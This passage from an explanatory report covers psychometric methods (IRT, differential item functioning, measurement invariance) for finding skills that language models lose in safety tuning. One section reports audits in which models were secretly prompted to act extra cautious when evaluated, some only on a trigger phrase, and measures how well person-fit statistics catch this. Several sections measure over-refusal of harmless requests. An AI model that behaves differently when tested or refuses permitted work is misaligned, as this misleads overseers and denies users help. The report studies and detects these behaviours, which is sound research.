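where *d* sets how easy the item is. The abilities in this formula are compensatory, meaning that strength in one can make up for weakness in another. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) gives the example of recognising a person by voice when the picture is too poor to show the face. If both weights are 1 and *d* is 0, a model with abilities of 2 and −1 has the same 73% chance as one with abilities of 0 and 1.

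The abilities in a multidimensional item response model have no names, and researchers can rotate the axes without changing any prediction. *SKILLEVAL* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) retrained IRTNet, a model of this kind with hundreds of abilities, and compared the results. The values for a given ability had a correlation of about zero between runs. Rotating one run to match another as closely as possible raised the average correlation to only 0.10 to 0.43. A fall in one of these abilities after safety tuning would be hard to interpret and might not appear in a second fit.

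Cognitive diagnosis models avoid this problem by linking each ability to a named skill. They use a table with a row for each item and a column for each skill, and a 1 wherever the item requires the skill. In classical versions such as DINA, a test-taker either has a skill or lacks it, and needs all of an item's skills to succeed. Real items don't always work that way, as two examples from Arda and colleagues show:

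| Skills the model has | Book-trading puzzle | Writing task with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 74% correct | 93% correct |
| Only the first | 33% | 97% |
| Only the second | 22% | 42% |
| Neither | 10% | 12% |

Models usually need two skills to solve the puzzle, tracking events and tracking trades. The writing task involves word counts and dialogue in Urdu, but skill with word counts is enough to complete it.

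### SkillEval and its 100 skills

SkillEval, built by Arda and colleagues, covers 3,811 models and 9,523 items from five English-language benchmarks in maths, science, reasoning and instruction-following. GPT-4o-mini named the skills each item requires, producing 13,276 different phrases, which clustering software grouped into 100 skills. The average skill has about 139 items, but 36 have fewer than ten. Three engineers checked 780 pairings of skills and items and accepted 83.6% of them by majority vote.

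The system predicts the chance that model *i* answers item *j* correctly as

$$P_{ij} = \sigma\!\left(f\big(\alpha_j(\boldsymbol{\theta}_i-\mathbf{d}_j)\odot\mathbf{q}_j\big)\right).$$

Here **θ** lists the model's mastery of each skill from 0 to 1, **d** lists the item's difficulty for each skill, and α is the item's discrimination. **q** is the item's row in the skill table, and multiplying by it (⊙) removes every skill the item does not require. A small neural network, *f*, combines what remains, and σ turns the result into a probability. The researchers designed the network so that greater mastery can never lower the predicted chance of success.

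Across five SkillEval training runs from different random starting points, a skill's mastery values had an average correlation of 0.96 between runs, far higher than IRTNet's. However, ordinary two-parameter IRT was better at predicting unseen answers to items that had appeared in training, even though it gives each model only one ability score. It ranked a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one 86% of the time, compared with 82% for SkillEval. Part of the reason is that it estimates each item's properties directly, whereas SkillEval predicts them from the item's text.

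Mastery also adds little to the scores that benchmarks already provide. Its correlation with accuracy on new items in the same skill was 0.73, partly because strong models do well at everything. Among the 41 skills with at least ten new items, the correlation was 0.35 after adjusting for overall accuracy and 0.02 after adjusting for accuracy on the benchmarks' 38 existing subtasks. A developer who already scores each subtask separately would therefore probably learn little more about how models differ in these skills, though the skill names might help explain a loss.

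### Skills before and after instruction tuning

Arda and colleagues compared 81 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. After tuning, average mastery rose by more than 0.01 for 38 skills and fell by more than 0.01 for 36. The researchers tested each skill across the 81 pairs, and 14 differences were significant after a Bonferroni correction. Eleven were improvements, mostly in following instructions, and three were losses of at most 0.06.

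These results make it unlikely that instruction tuning usually causes a large loss in the same well-measured skill across many models, but particular models could still have large losses. If mastery of a skill fell by 0.30 in eight pairs and rose by 0.03 in the other 73, the average change would be close to zero. The 36 small declines are weak evidence of real losses, because a difference of 0.01 may be within the error of the estimates. The correlation of 0.96 shows that models keep similar relative positions between training runs, but it does not measure that error. The effect of a mastery difference on accuracy depends on the difficulty of the items, so a difference of 0.06 should not be read as a fall of six percentage points.

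The comparison reveals even less about safety tuning because, like Harmon and colleagues' comparison of base and chat models, it cannot separate the effects of safety training from those of other training. The five benchmarks also do not test safety, tool use or languages other than English.

Skill profiles also require many answers from each model. Arda and colleagues tested how quickly the system could profile 200 models not seen in training. Skill estimates from 500 randomly chosen answers had an average correlation of only 0.57 with estimates from all 7,618 items. Choosing the most informative items for each model raised this to 0.66. A short test can therefore give a rough profile but may miss a loss in one skill.

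### Safety benchmarks and undisclosed model changes

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied IRT to safety benchmarks to find out how many different things these tests measure. They estimated one ability per benchmark for each of 134 models with complete results, then looked for fewer factors that could explain how those estimates varied. One factor explained 47% of the variation and three explained 77%. They named the three refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. The third is less certain, because when they fitted the individual items, two dimensions did best on one criterion and adding a third dimension brought smaller gains on another.

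The first factor shows how a safety average can hide a drawback of safety tuning. Models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful (correlations between −0.67 and −0.77). A model that refuses more of everything would gain on the first two tests and lose on the third, so its average could rise even as it became less helpful.

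The researchers also used IRT to detect changes in a model's behaviour. A person-fit statistic measures how improbable a whole set of answers is for a model of the estimated ability. Theirs adds up the logarithm of the probability of each observed answer and compares the total, ℓ, with its expected value:

$$l_z = \frac{\ell - \text{expected }\ell}{\text{standard deviation of }\ell}.$$

Failing an item with a 95% chance of success lowers the log-likelihood ℓ by 3.0, while failing one with a 50% chance lowers it by 0.7. A model that fails easy items and passes hard ones therefore gets a low ℓ, even if its total score is ordinary.

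To test this, the researchers gave models hidden instructions saying that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Some instructions applied to every item, some only to the model's weakest category of harm, and some only when a trigger phrase appeared. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models, person-fit detected 90% of the changes limited to one category and 97% of the triggered ones. It detected only 35% of the changes that applied to every item, because the model then resembled an ordinary model with a different ability. Comparing the model's ability on a 40-item test with its earlier ability detected 84% of these.

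Providers can change the model behind an online interface without telling users, so Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also compared answers item by item with a stored set. Among 8,911 pairs of models, 41 had abilities too similar for a 40-item test to separate, but these pairs still disagreed on a median of 1,052 items. Using 500 items each, they correctly identified 13 of the 14 distinct models behind 16 interfaces.

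One interface gave different results on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items after two months, compared with the 2.0% the researchers expected from repeated runs. But noise on this benchmark can be much higher, because the median disagreement between repeated runs of the same interface was 25%.

These audits suggest that safety tuning could produce an improbable pattern of answers if it damaged one skill, while a general loss would lower overall ability. But the artificial changes in the audits came from prompt instructions rather than training. A loss affecting 50 of 1,000 items might also be too small to make the whole pattern improbable, so developers would still need to examine each skill.

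### Related models, changing pools and saturated items

IRT calculations usually treat models as independent test-takers, but many models share a base model or training data. In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, the error in estimated item properties shrank roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of independent models. Running the same model again reduces noise in its answers but does not add a test-taker, and adding near-copies of a model helps little more. If a pool of 1,000 models consisted of near-copies of 50, the error could be about 4.5 times as large as the one calculated by assuming 1,000 independent models.

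Related models also resemble each other in real data. Takayama and Shimizu analysed MMLU results from 6,544 model entries and found that the relationship between ability and average score was different for models derived from Mistral than for most others. Land and Bikel reduced the problem by choosing 114 models whose right-or-wrong results all had pairwise correlations below 0.8. This removed near-duplicates, but the remaining models were still not independent, since the highest correlation was 0.78.

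Related items can also make a shortfall look more certain than it is. In the worked example, a correlation of only 0.05 between the errors on the skill's 50 items would raise the standard deviation from 2.6 to 4.6 and lower *z* from 3.9 to 2.2. The result would then no longer be significant after correction for testing 20 skills.

Item properties also depend on which models are in the pool. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, question whether standard IRT tools suit AI benchmarks, which have fewer test-takers and far more items than tests for people. They add that models' abilities may be skewed or clustered. In a summary of *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, the researchers acknowledge that future models will require new calibration.

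This dependence could hide the losses that safety tuning tends to cause. If most models in the pool refuse harmless questions that mention poisons, IRT will rate those questions as difficult. A newly tuned model that starts refusing them will then show little or no shortfall. Comparing it with its reference model would reveal the change, because the reference model would do better than expected on the same questions.

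Using more information from each answer can partly make up for a small pool of models. Takayama and Shimizu use the probability a model assigns to the correct option instead of scoring its answer right or wrong. In their simulations, they started with 100 models scored right or wrong. Adding 50 models scored by probability reduced the error in estimated item properties slightly more than adding another 100 scored right or wrong. The simulations assumed that both kinds of data measure the same thing, but real data may not. For 22 models with both kinds of MMLU results, ability estimates tended to be higher from right-or-wrong scores than from probabilities. Researchers should therefore score the reference and tuned models the same way.

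Saturated items, which nearly every model gets right, are a further difficulty. Under the two-parameter formula, the information that an item provides about ability is

$$I = a^2P(1-P).$$

If a model has a 99% chance of answering an item correctly, that item provides about 1/25 as much information about the model's ability as an item with the same discrimination that it has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Zhou and colleagues found that item difficulties in their 11 benchmarks rarely exceeded 1, while the strongest models had abilities above 3.

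Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, reply that ability can still separate models near the top of the scale. On 1,000 adversarial prompts, 67 of 77 models gave safe responses more than 95% of the time, yet their abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. But much of that separation arises because the ability scale stretches differences near the top. Scores of 95.7% and 99.9% correspond to 43 unsafe responses and 1, a difference already obvious from the counts. At the very top, a model's exact position depends on only a few responses.

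Before fitting an IRT model, researchers often remove items that do not help to rank models. Land and Bikel dropped 1,685 items, 8% of their collection, because every generative model gave the same answer, which in most cases was correct. Such items can still reveal a loss, as when a newly tuned model fails a question that every other model answers correctly. Developers who use IRT to look for damage should therefore keep these items and count the tuned model's failures on them separately.

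## Can differential item functioning find the questions that tuning made harder?

Differential item functioning (DIF) analysis can find questions that became harder for tuned models relative to the rest of the test. It needs results from many models before and after tuning, and it misses a loss that affects every question equally. Nobody appears to have published a test of it on safety tuning. Researchers have used it in one study to compare OpenAI's models with Anthropic's, and in another to compare chatbots with students. In both studies, the number of flagged questions depended heavily on the method.

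### Unequal scores and unequal questions

Differential item functioning (DIF) occurs when people of equal ability have different chances of answering an item correctly because they belong to different groups. *Checking Equity* (Martinková, Drabinová and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a maths question that asks pupils to work out the tip for a waiter. Some pupils who are still learning English can calculate a percentage but know "tip" only as the top of an object, so the question is harder for them than for native speakers who are equally good at maths.

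A gap in average scores between groups does not show that a test has items with DIF. On a 20-question physiology test, 246 men averaged 12.70 and 405 women 11.92, a statistically significant gap. But three DIF methods flagged none of the questions, so the researchers concluded that the groups differed in how well they understood the subject. Psychometricians call a real difference in ability between groups *impact*.

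Items can also have DIF when the groups' average scores are equal. The same researchers simulated 1,000 men and 1,000 women with identical distributions of total scores, but made two of the 20 questions work differently for the two groups. All three methods flagged exactly those two. A skill lost in safety tuning and hidden by gains elsewhere would produce a similar pattern.

Researchers can look for such a loss by treating reference models as one group and tuned models as the other. An item has differential item functioning (DIF) if a tuned model is less likely to answer it correctly than a reference model of the same overall ability. Test developers usually treat an item flagged for DIF as a possible defect and may remove it. In this comparison, the flagged items are the evidence of damage, so removing them would hide the loss.

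Someone still has to read the flagged items. In a Czech medical school admission test, an item about childhood illnesses was easier for women than for men of equal ability. The faculty kept it because doctors need to know about childhood illnesses. Similarly, an item flagged after safety tuning might have a wrong answer key, or be a question the model is now meant to refuse.

### The Mantel–Haenszel method on one item

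The most common DIF method sorts test-takers into bands of similar ability and compares the two groups within each band. Suppose 40 reference models and 40 tuned models take the same benchmark, and their total scores divide each group evenly into a lower and an upper band. These are their results on one item:

| Ability band | Group | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Reference | 12 | 8 |
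| Lower | Tuned | 6 | 14 |
| Upper | Reference | 18 | 2 |
| Upper | Tuned | 13 | 7 |

The odds of a correct answer are the number right divided by the number wrong. In the lower band they are 12/8 for the reference models and 6/14 for the tuned ones, so the odds ratio is 3.5. In the upper band it is 4.8. The Mantel–Haenszel method combines the bands into a common odds ratio. If *A* and *B* are the reference models' right and wrong answers in a band, *C* and *D* are the tuned models', and *N* is the total, then

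$$\alpha = \frac{\sum AD/N}{\sum BC/N} = \frac{12\times14/40 + 18\times7/40}{8\times6/40 + 2\times13/40} = \frac{7.35}{1.85} = 3.97.$$

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no DIF. Here, the odds of a correct answer are about four times as high for a reference model as for a tuned model in the same band. If a reference model had a 50% chance of answering correctly, a tuned model in the same band would have about a 20% chance.

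Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large American testing organisation, converts the ratio to a scale called delta:

$$\Delta = -2.35\ln(\alpha) = -2.35 \times 1.38 = -3.24.$$

A negative value means the item favours the reference group. ETS then sorts items into three classes, for which *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) gives the full rule:

| Class | Rule (ignoring the sign of delta) |
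|---|---|
| A, negligible | Below 1, or not significantly different from zero |
| B, moderate | Every other item |
| C, large | At least 1.5, and significantly greater than 1 |

Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková (2026) translate the cut-offs into probabilities in *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning*. If the reference group has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, a delta of −1 means the other group has about a 39% chance, and a delta of −1.5 means it has about a 35% chance.

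The example item only just falls in class C. Its delta has a standard error of about 1.25, so it lies 1.8 standard errors beyond −1, and a one-sided test requires 1.65. The 95% interval runs from −5.7 to −0.8, so the true effect could be negligible or very large. The method's own significance test gives a χ² of 5.8 and a *p* of 0.016, which would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for even four items, let alone a benchmark of 1,000.

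The strict rule for class C protects against false alarms but misses many real effects. *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* (Zwick, 2012) found that the rule often has a low detection rate even in large samples. Developers who looked only at class C items after tuning could therefore overlook real losses.

### When only some models lose the item

The example shows uniform DIF, in which the item favours the same group at every level of ability. Non-uniform DIF, which changes with ability, could realistically occur after tuning. Larger models usually lost fewer answers in Harmon and colleagues' study, so weak models might lose an item that strong ones keep.

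The Mantel–Haenszel method can miss DIF that changes direction. If the lower band stays the same but the groups in the upper band are swapped, 13 of 20 reference models and 18 of 20 tuned models in the upper band answer correctly. Half of the tuned models then do much worse than their reference counterparts, and half do much better. Because these opposite effects cancel, as they do in an average, the common odds ratio falls to 1.11 and delta shrinks to −0.26, which is negligible.

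Logistic regression can detect both kinds. It predicts the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer from ability, group and the two combined:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\theta + \beta_2 G + \beta_3\theta G.$$

Here θ is a measure of ability, such as the total score, and *G* is 0 for reference models and 1 for tuned ones. If β₂ is negative and β₃ is zero, the item is harder for tuned models by the same amount at every ability. If β₃ is not zero, the size of the effect, and possibly its direction, depends on ability. Researchers fit the formula with and without the group terms and test whether they improve the fit more than chance would. For uniform DIF, 2.35 × β₂ is on the same scale as delta, so a delta of −3.24 corresponds to a β₂ of −1.38.

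IRT methods replace the total score with an estimated ability. They estimate each item's difficulty and discrimination separately for the two groups, then compare the estimates. A likelihood-ratio test compares how well a model fits the data when the groups share an item's properties and when each group has its own. A Wald test divides the differences in the properties by their estimated error. Raju's test measures the area between the two groups' curves relating ability to the chance of success.

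These estimates are more precise, but they need far more data. *Checking Equity* cites a recommendation of 500 test-takers in each group for the three-parameter formula. With 246 men in the physiology data, the estimates for one hard question were so unstable that the researchers removed the question. Arda and colleagues compared 81 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, which would fall well short of 500 in each group.

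### Why a general loss disappears

All these methods need a measure of ability, and they calculate it from the same test on which tuning may have hurt performance. If tuning makes every item harder by the same amount, tuned models get lower scores, and each is compared with weaker reference models for which the items are just as hard. No item stands out, and the loss appears as a drop in ability.

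The problem goes deeper than the choice of matching score. In a simple IRT formula, the log-odds of a correct answer are

$$a\theta + d + \delta,$$

where *d* is the item's easiness and δ is the extra effect of belonging to the tuned group. Raise every tuned model's ability by some amount *c* and lower every δ by *a* × *c*, and all the predicted probabilities stay the same. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, explain that responses alone therefore cannot separate a change in ability from changes in the items. Researchers have to make an assumption, usually that certain items did not change. Those are the anchor items.

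Wallin and Huang illustrate what happens when the anchor is wrong with five items that all have the same discrimination. Here is their example with the signs reversed, so that tuning damages items 4 and 5 and leaves the other three alone:

| | True change | Estimate with item 1 as anchor | Estimate with item 5 as anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | +0.8 |
| Item 4 | −0.6 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
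| Item 5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Average ability | 0 | 0 | −0.8 |

With item 5 as the anchor, the most damaged item appears unchanged, and four others seem to have become easier for a group that has lost ability. Both sets of estimates fit the data equally well. The differences are in log-odds, so a change of −0.8 would lower an 80% chance of success to 64%.

This ambiguity is less serious for tuning than for schools, because a tuned model can be compared with its own earlier version, while two groups of pupils may have differed before the test. If accuracy on an item fell by more than noise can explain, tuning made the model worse at that item, whatever share of the fall the analysis assigns to ability. Developers can therefore check every item that DIF flags against its raw change in accuracy. If an item seems to have become easier but tuning did not affect it, its raw accuracy will not have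 risen. DIF adds a way to tell whether the losses are concentrated in particular items.

### Choosing the items to trust

An item is a good anchor for measuring the effects of safety tuning only if the tuning cannot have affected it, and few items meet that condition. Refusal training can lower performance even on maths problems, which might seem far removed from harmful requests. It cut the MATH500 score of Huang and colleagues' reasoning model by nearly half.

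The choice of anchor question can change how many questions appear to differ in difficulty. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) compares two groups of students who took a 13-question exam in back-to-back sessions. Almost all the other questions differed between the groups when one question was the anchor, but only three differed substantially when another was used.

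Purification is a common way to choose anchors from the data. Researchers start with all the items, flag those that seem to have DIF, recalculate ability without them, and repeat until the list stops changing. Zwick, Ye and Isham (2013) simulated 40 conditions in *An Investigation of the Efficacy of Criterion Refinement Procedures in Mantel-Haenszel DIF Analysis* and found that purification helped when all the affected items favoured the same group, but made results slightly worse when the effects were balanced. They recommend it when the pattern is unknown, because leaving contaminated items in can do more harm.

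But a stable list of anchors may still be wrong, since the first round of flags depends on the contaminated score. *Testing Whether Reported Treatment Effects are Unduly Dependent on the Specific Outcome Measure Used* (Halpin and Gilbert, 2024) warns that item-by-item methods can fail badly when more than about 20% of items have DIF in the same direction.

Robust scaling estimates the change in ability from the shift that most items share and treats the remaining items as outliers, so anchors don't have to be chosen one by one. A simple version uses the median shift. In the five-item example, the median is zero, so the method correctly identifies ability as unchanged and items 4 and 5 as damaged.

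If tuning instead lowered items 1, 2 and 3 by 0.8 and did not change items 4 and 5, the median would be −0.8, so the three damaged items would look normal and the two unchanged ones would look improved. Wallin and Huang list widespread DIF in one direction among the field's unsolved problems, and heavy refusal training could produce that pattern. These methods are better suited to a loss confined to a minority of items, which is also the kind an average is most likely to hide.

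### One pair of models is too few

Developers usually want to compare one reference model with one tuned model. If the two are in the same ability band, each item's table contains only two answers. For a lost item, *AD*/*N* is 1/2 and *BC*/*N* is zero, so the odds ratio is infinite. The ratio is zero for a gained item and undefined (0/0) for an unchanged one, so the method only reproduces the list of flips.

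Running each model 20 times would fill the table, but only with data about those two models, and the repeated-run tests already described compare them more directly. To learn what a safety-tuning method tends to do, researchers would have to apply it to many base models and test each one before and after. Testing enough models seems feasible, since Fonseca Rivera and colleagues obtained complete results on all eight of their safety benchmarks for 169 models, but tuning them all in the same way would take more work than testing them.

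Such a study would violate another assumption, that the two groups are independent. Each tuned model inherits most of its strengths and weaknesses from its reference model, so their answers tend to agree. Ignoring this usually makes the estimated change look less certain than it is, because the variance of a difference is

$$\text{Var}(\text{after}) + \text{Var}(\text{before}) - 2\,\text{Cov}(\text{before}, \text{after}),$$

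and leaving out a positive covariance makes the result too large.

In the worked example, 30 of the 40 reference models and 19 of the 40 tuned models answered the item correctly. If each tuned model is paired with its reference model, and 11 pairs went from right to wrong after tuning while none went from wrong to right, an exact two-sided McNemar test gives a *p* of 0.001, compared with 0.016 from the Mantel–Haenszel test. However, McNemar's test does not match models on ability, so it would also count any part of the drop on this item that came from a general loss of ability.

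Similarity between pairs has the opposite effect. Counting variants of one base model as separate cases makes the evidence look too strong, as it does in an IRT pool, and the two errors won't necessarily cancel out.

### Tuning as a treatment

Education researchers face a comparable problem when they test a teaching programme. A programme may improve pupils' understanding of a subject, or it may only help with the particular questions on the test. In Halpin and Gilbert's formula, the average score on item *i* depends on both:

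$$\text{average score} = a_i \times (\text{average ability}) + b_i + c_i T.$$

*T* is 1 for pupils who received the programme and 0 for the others. The programme's effect on ability influences responses to every item through *aᵢ*, while *cᵢ* is an extra effect on item *i* alone. Treatment status takes the place of group membership, and *cᵢ* is the DIF for that item.

They then compare two estimates of the effect on ability. The ordinary estimate averages over all items. The robust estimate gives little or no weight to items that do not fit the general pattern, and it approaches the true effect in large samples as long as fewer than half the items have DIF. If the two estimates differ by more than chance can explain, the reported effect depends on which items the test included.

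After tuning, comparing the average change with a robust estimate, here the median, would help distinguish a general loss from a concentrated one. In the five-item example, the average change is −0.28 and the median is zero, because two damaged items account for the whole fall. If every item had fallen by 0.28, both would be −0.28. If three items had fallen by 0.8 and the other two had not changed, the average would be −0.48 and the median −0.8. The robust estimate would be wrong, but the gap would still show that the loss was uneven.

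Halpin and Gilbert applied the test to 34 datasets from 22 randomised trials in 13 countries. Reported effects tend to be larger when researchers write their own tests, and much of that difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for DIF. They also cite a reanalysis in which the effect varied significantly between items on 46 of 73 outcome measures, and another study that found significant effects on particular items despite an overall effect of zero. Hidden changes of this kind are therefore common in education, but this is weak evidence of how common they are in language models.

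The trials compared different pupils, so the method needs adapting for pairs of models. One way is to give both members of pair *p* the same starting ability:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta_p - b_i + T(\beta_p + c_i).$$

Here *T* is 1 for the tuned model, β*ₚ* is that pair's general change in ability, and *cᵢ* is the extra effect of tuning on item *i* across all pairs. Strengths that both versions share across the whole test no longer count as evidence of a difference between them. The formula still needs an assumption about the *cᵢ*, for example that their median is zero.

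The other way is to estimate item properties separately before and after tuning and include the covariance between the two sets of estimates. *aiDIF*, a software package for comparing human and AI scoring of the same answers, has an option for this. According to its documentation, treating such data as independent overstates the variance.

### OpenAI and Anthropic models on HarmBench

Researchers have used DIF analysis on AI safety benchmarks, but to compare developers. Stewart, Botter and colleagues applied it to the refusal benchmark HarmBench in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (October 2026). Their data covered 81 models and 398 items and came from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard run by Stanford University. They compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic, which had similar average scores of 86.6% and 88.9%.

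They estimated each model's refusal ability with IRT, sorted the models into three ability bands and applied the Mantel–Haenszel method to every item. As a check, they repeated the comparison with logistic regression. To set the cut-off, they simulated 5,000 sets of results in which the developer made no difference and recorded the largest statistic in each. They flagged only items whose statistic exceeded the 95th percentile of those maximums, which keeps the chance of any false flag at about 5% if the simulation is realistic.

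HarmBench contains three types of item. The researchers first matched models on a single ability for the whole benchmark, then on a separate ability for each type:

| Models matched on | Items | Mantel–Haenszel flags | Logistic regression flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole benchmark | 398 | 13 | 17 |
| Direct requests | 199 | 0 | 2 |
| Requests within a longer context | 99 | 1 | 0 |
| Requests for copyrighted text | 100 | 0 | 0 |

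Most flags disappeared when the researchers matched models within item type, probably because HarmBench measures more than one ability, as their other analyses also suggest. If one developer's models are better at withholding copyrighted text and the other's at refusing direct requests, models with the same overall score will differ on many items of both types.

Matching within type may also have hidden real differences, because the ability estimates come from the same items being tested. A developer whose models are weak on a whole type of request gets a lower ability estimate for that type. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge this and do not conclude that the developers' models behave alike. Each band also has an average of only seven OpenAI models and fewer than four Anthropic models, so the method could easily miss a moderate effect.

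Some differences may remain even after matching within type. With a looser cut-off applied to each item separately, the Mantel–Haenszel method flagged 94 items when matching on the single score and 50 when matching within type, compared with about 20 expected by chance. Some of the excess could arise because models from the same developer share training methods, while the simulation treated them as independent.

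The choice of matching score determines which losses from safety tuning the analysis can find. In the hypothetical benchmark where tuning cut one skill from 40 correct answers to 30, matching on overall ability could flag items in the damaged skill, so it is the better choice for a developer looking for that kind of damage. Matching on ability in that skill would hide the loss shared across the skill and flag only items that changed more or less than the others in it, which helps to find unusual items.

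The same study shows impact without DIF. Models available only through their developers' services averaged 77.6% on HarmBench, compared with 50.7% for those with downloadable weights, but neither method flagged any items. A 27-point gap can evidently go unflagged when it is spread across the test, so a large safety tax spread over every item could too.

### Students and chatbots

Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, compared six chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with human test-takers on two exams, a 22-question chemistry test taken by 931 students and a 40-question maths section of a university entrance exam taken by over 4,800 people. They ran each chatbot 20 times and treated each of the 120 sets of answers as an artificial student.

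The Mantel–Haenszel method flagged 17 chemistry questions and 29 maths questions. Logistic regression with a minimum effect size flagged 10 on each exam. On one chemistry question about conservation of mass, the chatbots were right 98% of the time and the students 48%. On another, which required a calculation with gas volumes and close attention to wording, the chatbots were right 37% of the time and the students 78%. Two chemistry experts who read the flagged questions thought that the chatbots did well where fixed rules applied and worse with diagrams, subtle wording and long calculations.

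The paper reports opposite directions of differential item functioning from Mantel–Haenszel and logistic regression on all 20 questions that both methods flagged. The Mantel–Haenszel results look mislabelled, because the raw chemistry scores agree with logistic regression in every case.

To measure false alarms, the researchers replaced the chatbots with random samples of 60 people and repeated the analysis 50 times. The Mantel–Haenszel method flagged many questions once or twice and several in 8 to 10% of the runs. Logistic regression never flagged a maths question, but it flagged three chemistry questions in more than 10% of the runs. Success on those three was almost unrelated to students' scores on the rest of the test. The researchers therefore recommend using logistic regression, and only on questions whose correlation with the score on the rest of the test is at least 0.2.

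Their case against the Mantel–Haenszel method is weaker than it sounds, because a test at the 5% level should produce two or three false flags per question in 50 runs, which is roughly what they found. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, a study from the testing organisation ACT, is more favourable to the method, which gave no more false flags than expected in the study's simulations.

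The check also misses a larger problem, which is that 20 runs of one chatbot are likely to repeat the same mistakes, while the people in the random samples answered independently. The study therefore has six chatbots from three developers rather than 120 independent test-takers, and its significance tests probably overstate the evidence. Very large gaps on single questions are still convincing for these six chatbots, but they may not apply to others.

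A study of tuning could improve on this check by randomly dividing the reference models into two groups, keeping variants of the same base model together, and running the DIF analysis as if one group had been tuned. Any flags would be false, so their number would show how many to expect by chance.

### Has anyone tried it on safety tuning?

Searches of arXiv in December 2026 found no study that uses DIF or measurement invariance to compare models before and after safety tuning, RLHF, DPO or instruction tuning. The searches did not cover work published only elsewhere. Using DIF to find abilities lost in safety tuning therefore remains a proposal.

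Education researchers have already used this method to study change. *Checking Equity* describes a survey of pupils' interest in health science, where comparing successive cohorts with logistic regression identified three items with small differences over time. Those three were about whether pupils wanted to spend more time learning science, while most of the survey was about what they thought of the science they were already doing.

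## Does a benchmark still measure the same thing after tuning?

A benchmark may not measure the same thing after tuning. If tuning changes how willing a model is to answer, or how well it follows the answer format, the same score can reflect less knowledge than before. Tests of measurement invariance can detect such a shift across a whole benchmark, but they need results from many reference and tuned models. Neither these tests nor DIF analysis appears to have been tried on tuning. The existing evidence is indirect. HarmBench scores reflect several abilities rather than one, and on a public leaderboard some types of tuning are associated with better instruction-following and worse reasoning.

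### One score, three ingredients

To get credit for a benchmark question, a model has to be able to answer it correctly, answer instead of refusing, and put the answer in a form that the scoring rule accepts.

| Number of questions | Reference model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Model knows the answer | 800 | 750 |
| Model knows the answer and gives it | 800 | 600 |
| Scoring rule accepts the answer | 600 | 600 |
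| Topline score | 60% | 60% |

The reference model answers every question but puts a quarter of its correct answers in the wrong format. The tuned model always uses the right format, but it has lost 50 of those correct answers and withholds a fifth of the rest. Both models score 60% because the better formatting offsets the lost and withheld answers.

The score can also stop ranking models by knowledge. If all reference models make format errors at the same rate, the model with more knowledge scores higher. But tuned models may refuse at different rates. A tuned model that could answer 900 questions correctly but answers only 60% of them scores 54%, below the tuned model in the table, which could answer 750.

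*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (January 2026) reports that instruction-tuned models beat their base versions on GSM8K, a school maths test, when the prompt included solved examples. Without examples, the tuned models did worse, by 32.7% for Llama 3 70B and 31.2% for Kimi K2. Removing the examples cannot have changed what either version knew, so at least one comparison reflects more than mathematical knowledge. The study also sampled answers differently for base and tuned models, which may explain part of the gap.

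### The four levels of invariance

A test has measurement invariance if test-takers of equal ability have the same chances of every possible result, whichever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, give the definition that William Meredith published in 1993:

$$F(X \mid \xi, g) = F(X \mid \xi).$$

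*F* is the distribution of results *X*, ξ is the ability and *g* is the group. To test the property, researchers usually assume that the score on item *i* depends on ability in a straight line:

$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i\,\xi + \varepsilon_i.$$

The loading λ is how much the score rises with each unit of ability. The intercept α is the expected score at an ability of zero, and the residual ε covers everything else. This is the formula of confirmatory factor analysis. *A large-scale empirical investigation of measurement invariance decisions* (Baghaei, Strietholt and Christiansen, 2026) compares its multi-group version with multi-group IRT, the other main framework. In IRT, discrimination corresponds to the loading and easiness to the intercept.

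Researchers fit the formula to both groups together and require more of it to be equal at each level:

| Level | What must be equal | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items depend on which ability | Only the general structure |
| Metric | Loadings as well | How ability relates to other things, such as model size |
| Scalar | Intercepts as well | The groups' average abilities |
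| Strict | Residual variances as well | The spread of the groups' observed scores too |

Tuning could break any of these conditions. If tuned models differ in willingness to answer, their scores depend on a second trait, so the structure has changed. If they all withhold the same fifth of their answers, as in the example, the score rises by 0.80 points for each extra point of knowledge instead of 0.75, so the loadings differ. If they refuse only questions that mention poisons, the intercepts of those items fall.

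### Judging the fit

Each added requirement makes the formula fit the data less well, so researchers set a limit on how much worse it may get. One common measure is the comparative fit index:

$$\text{CFI} = 1 - \frac{\chi^2 - df}{\chi^2_0 - df_0}.$$

Here χ² measures the mismatch between the formula and the data, and *df* is the mismatch expected by chance if the formula is right. The subscript 0 marks a baseline in which all items are unrelated. A perfect fit gives a CFI of 1. The other common measure, RMSEA, adjusts the excess mismatch for sample size and the formula's complexity, and a perfect fit gives 0.

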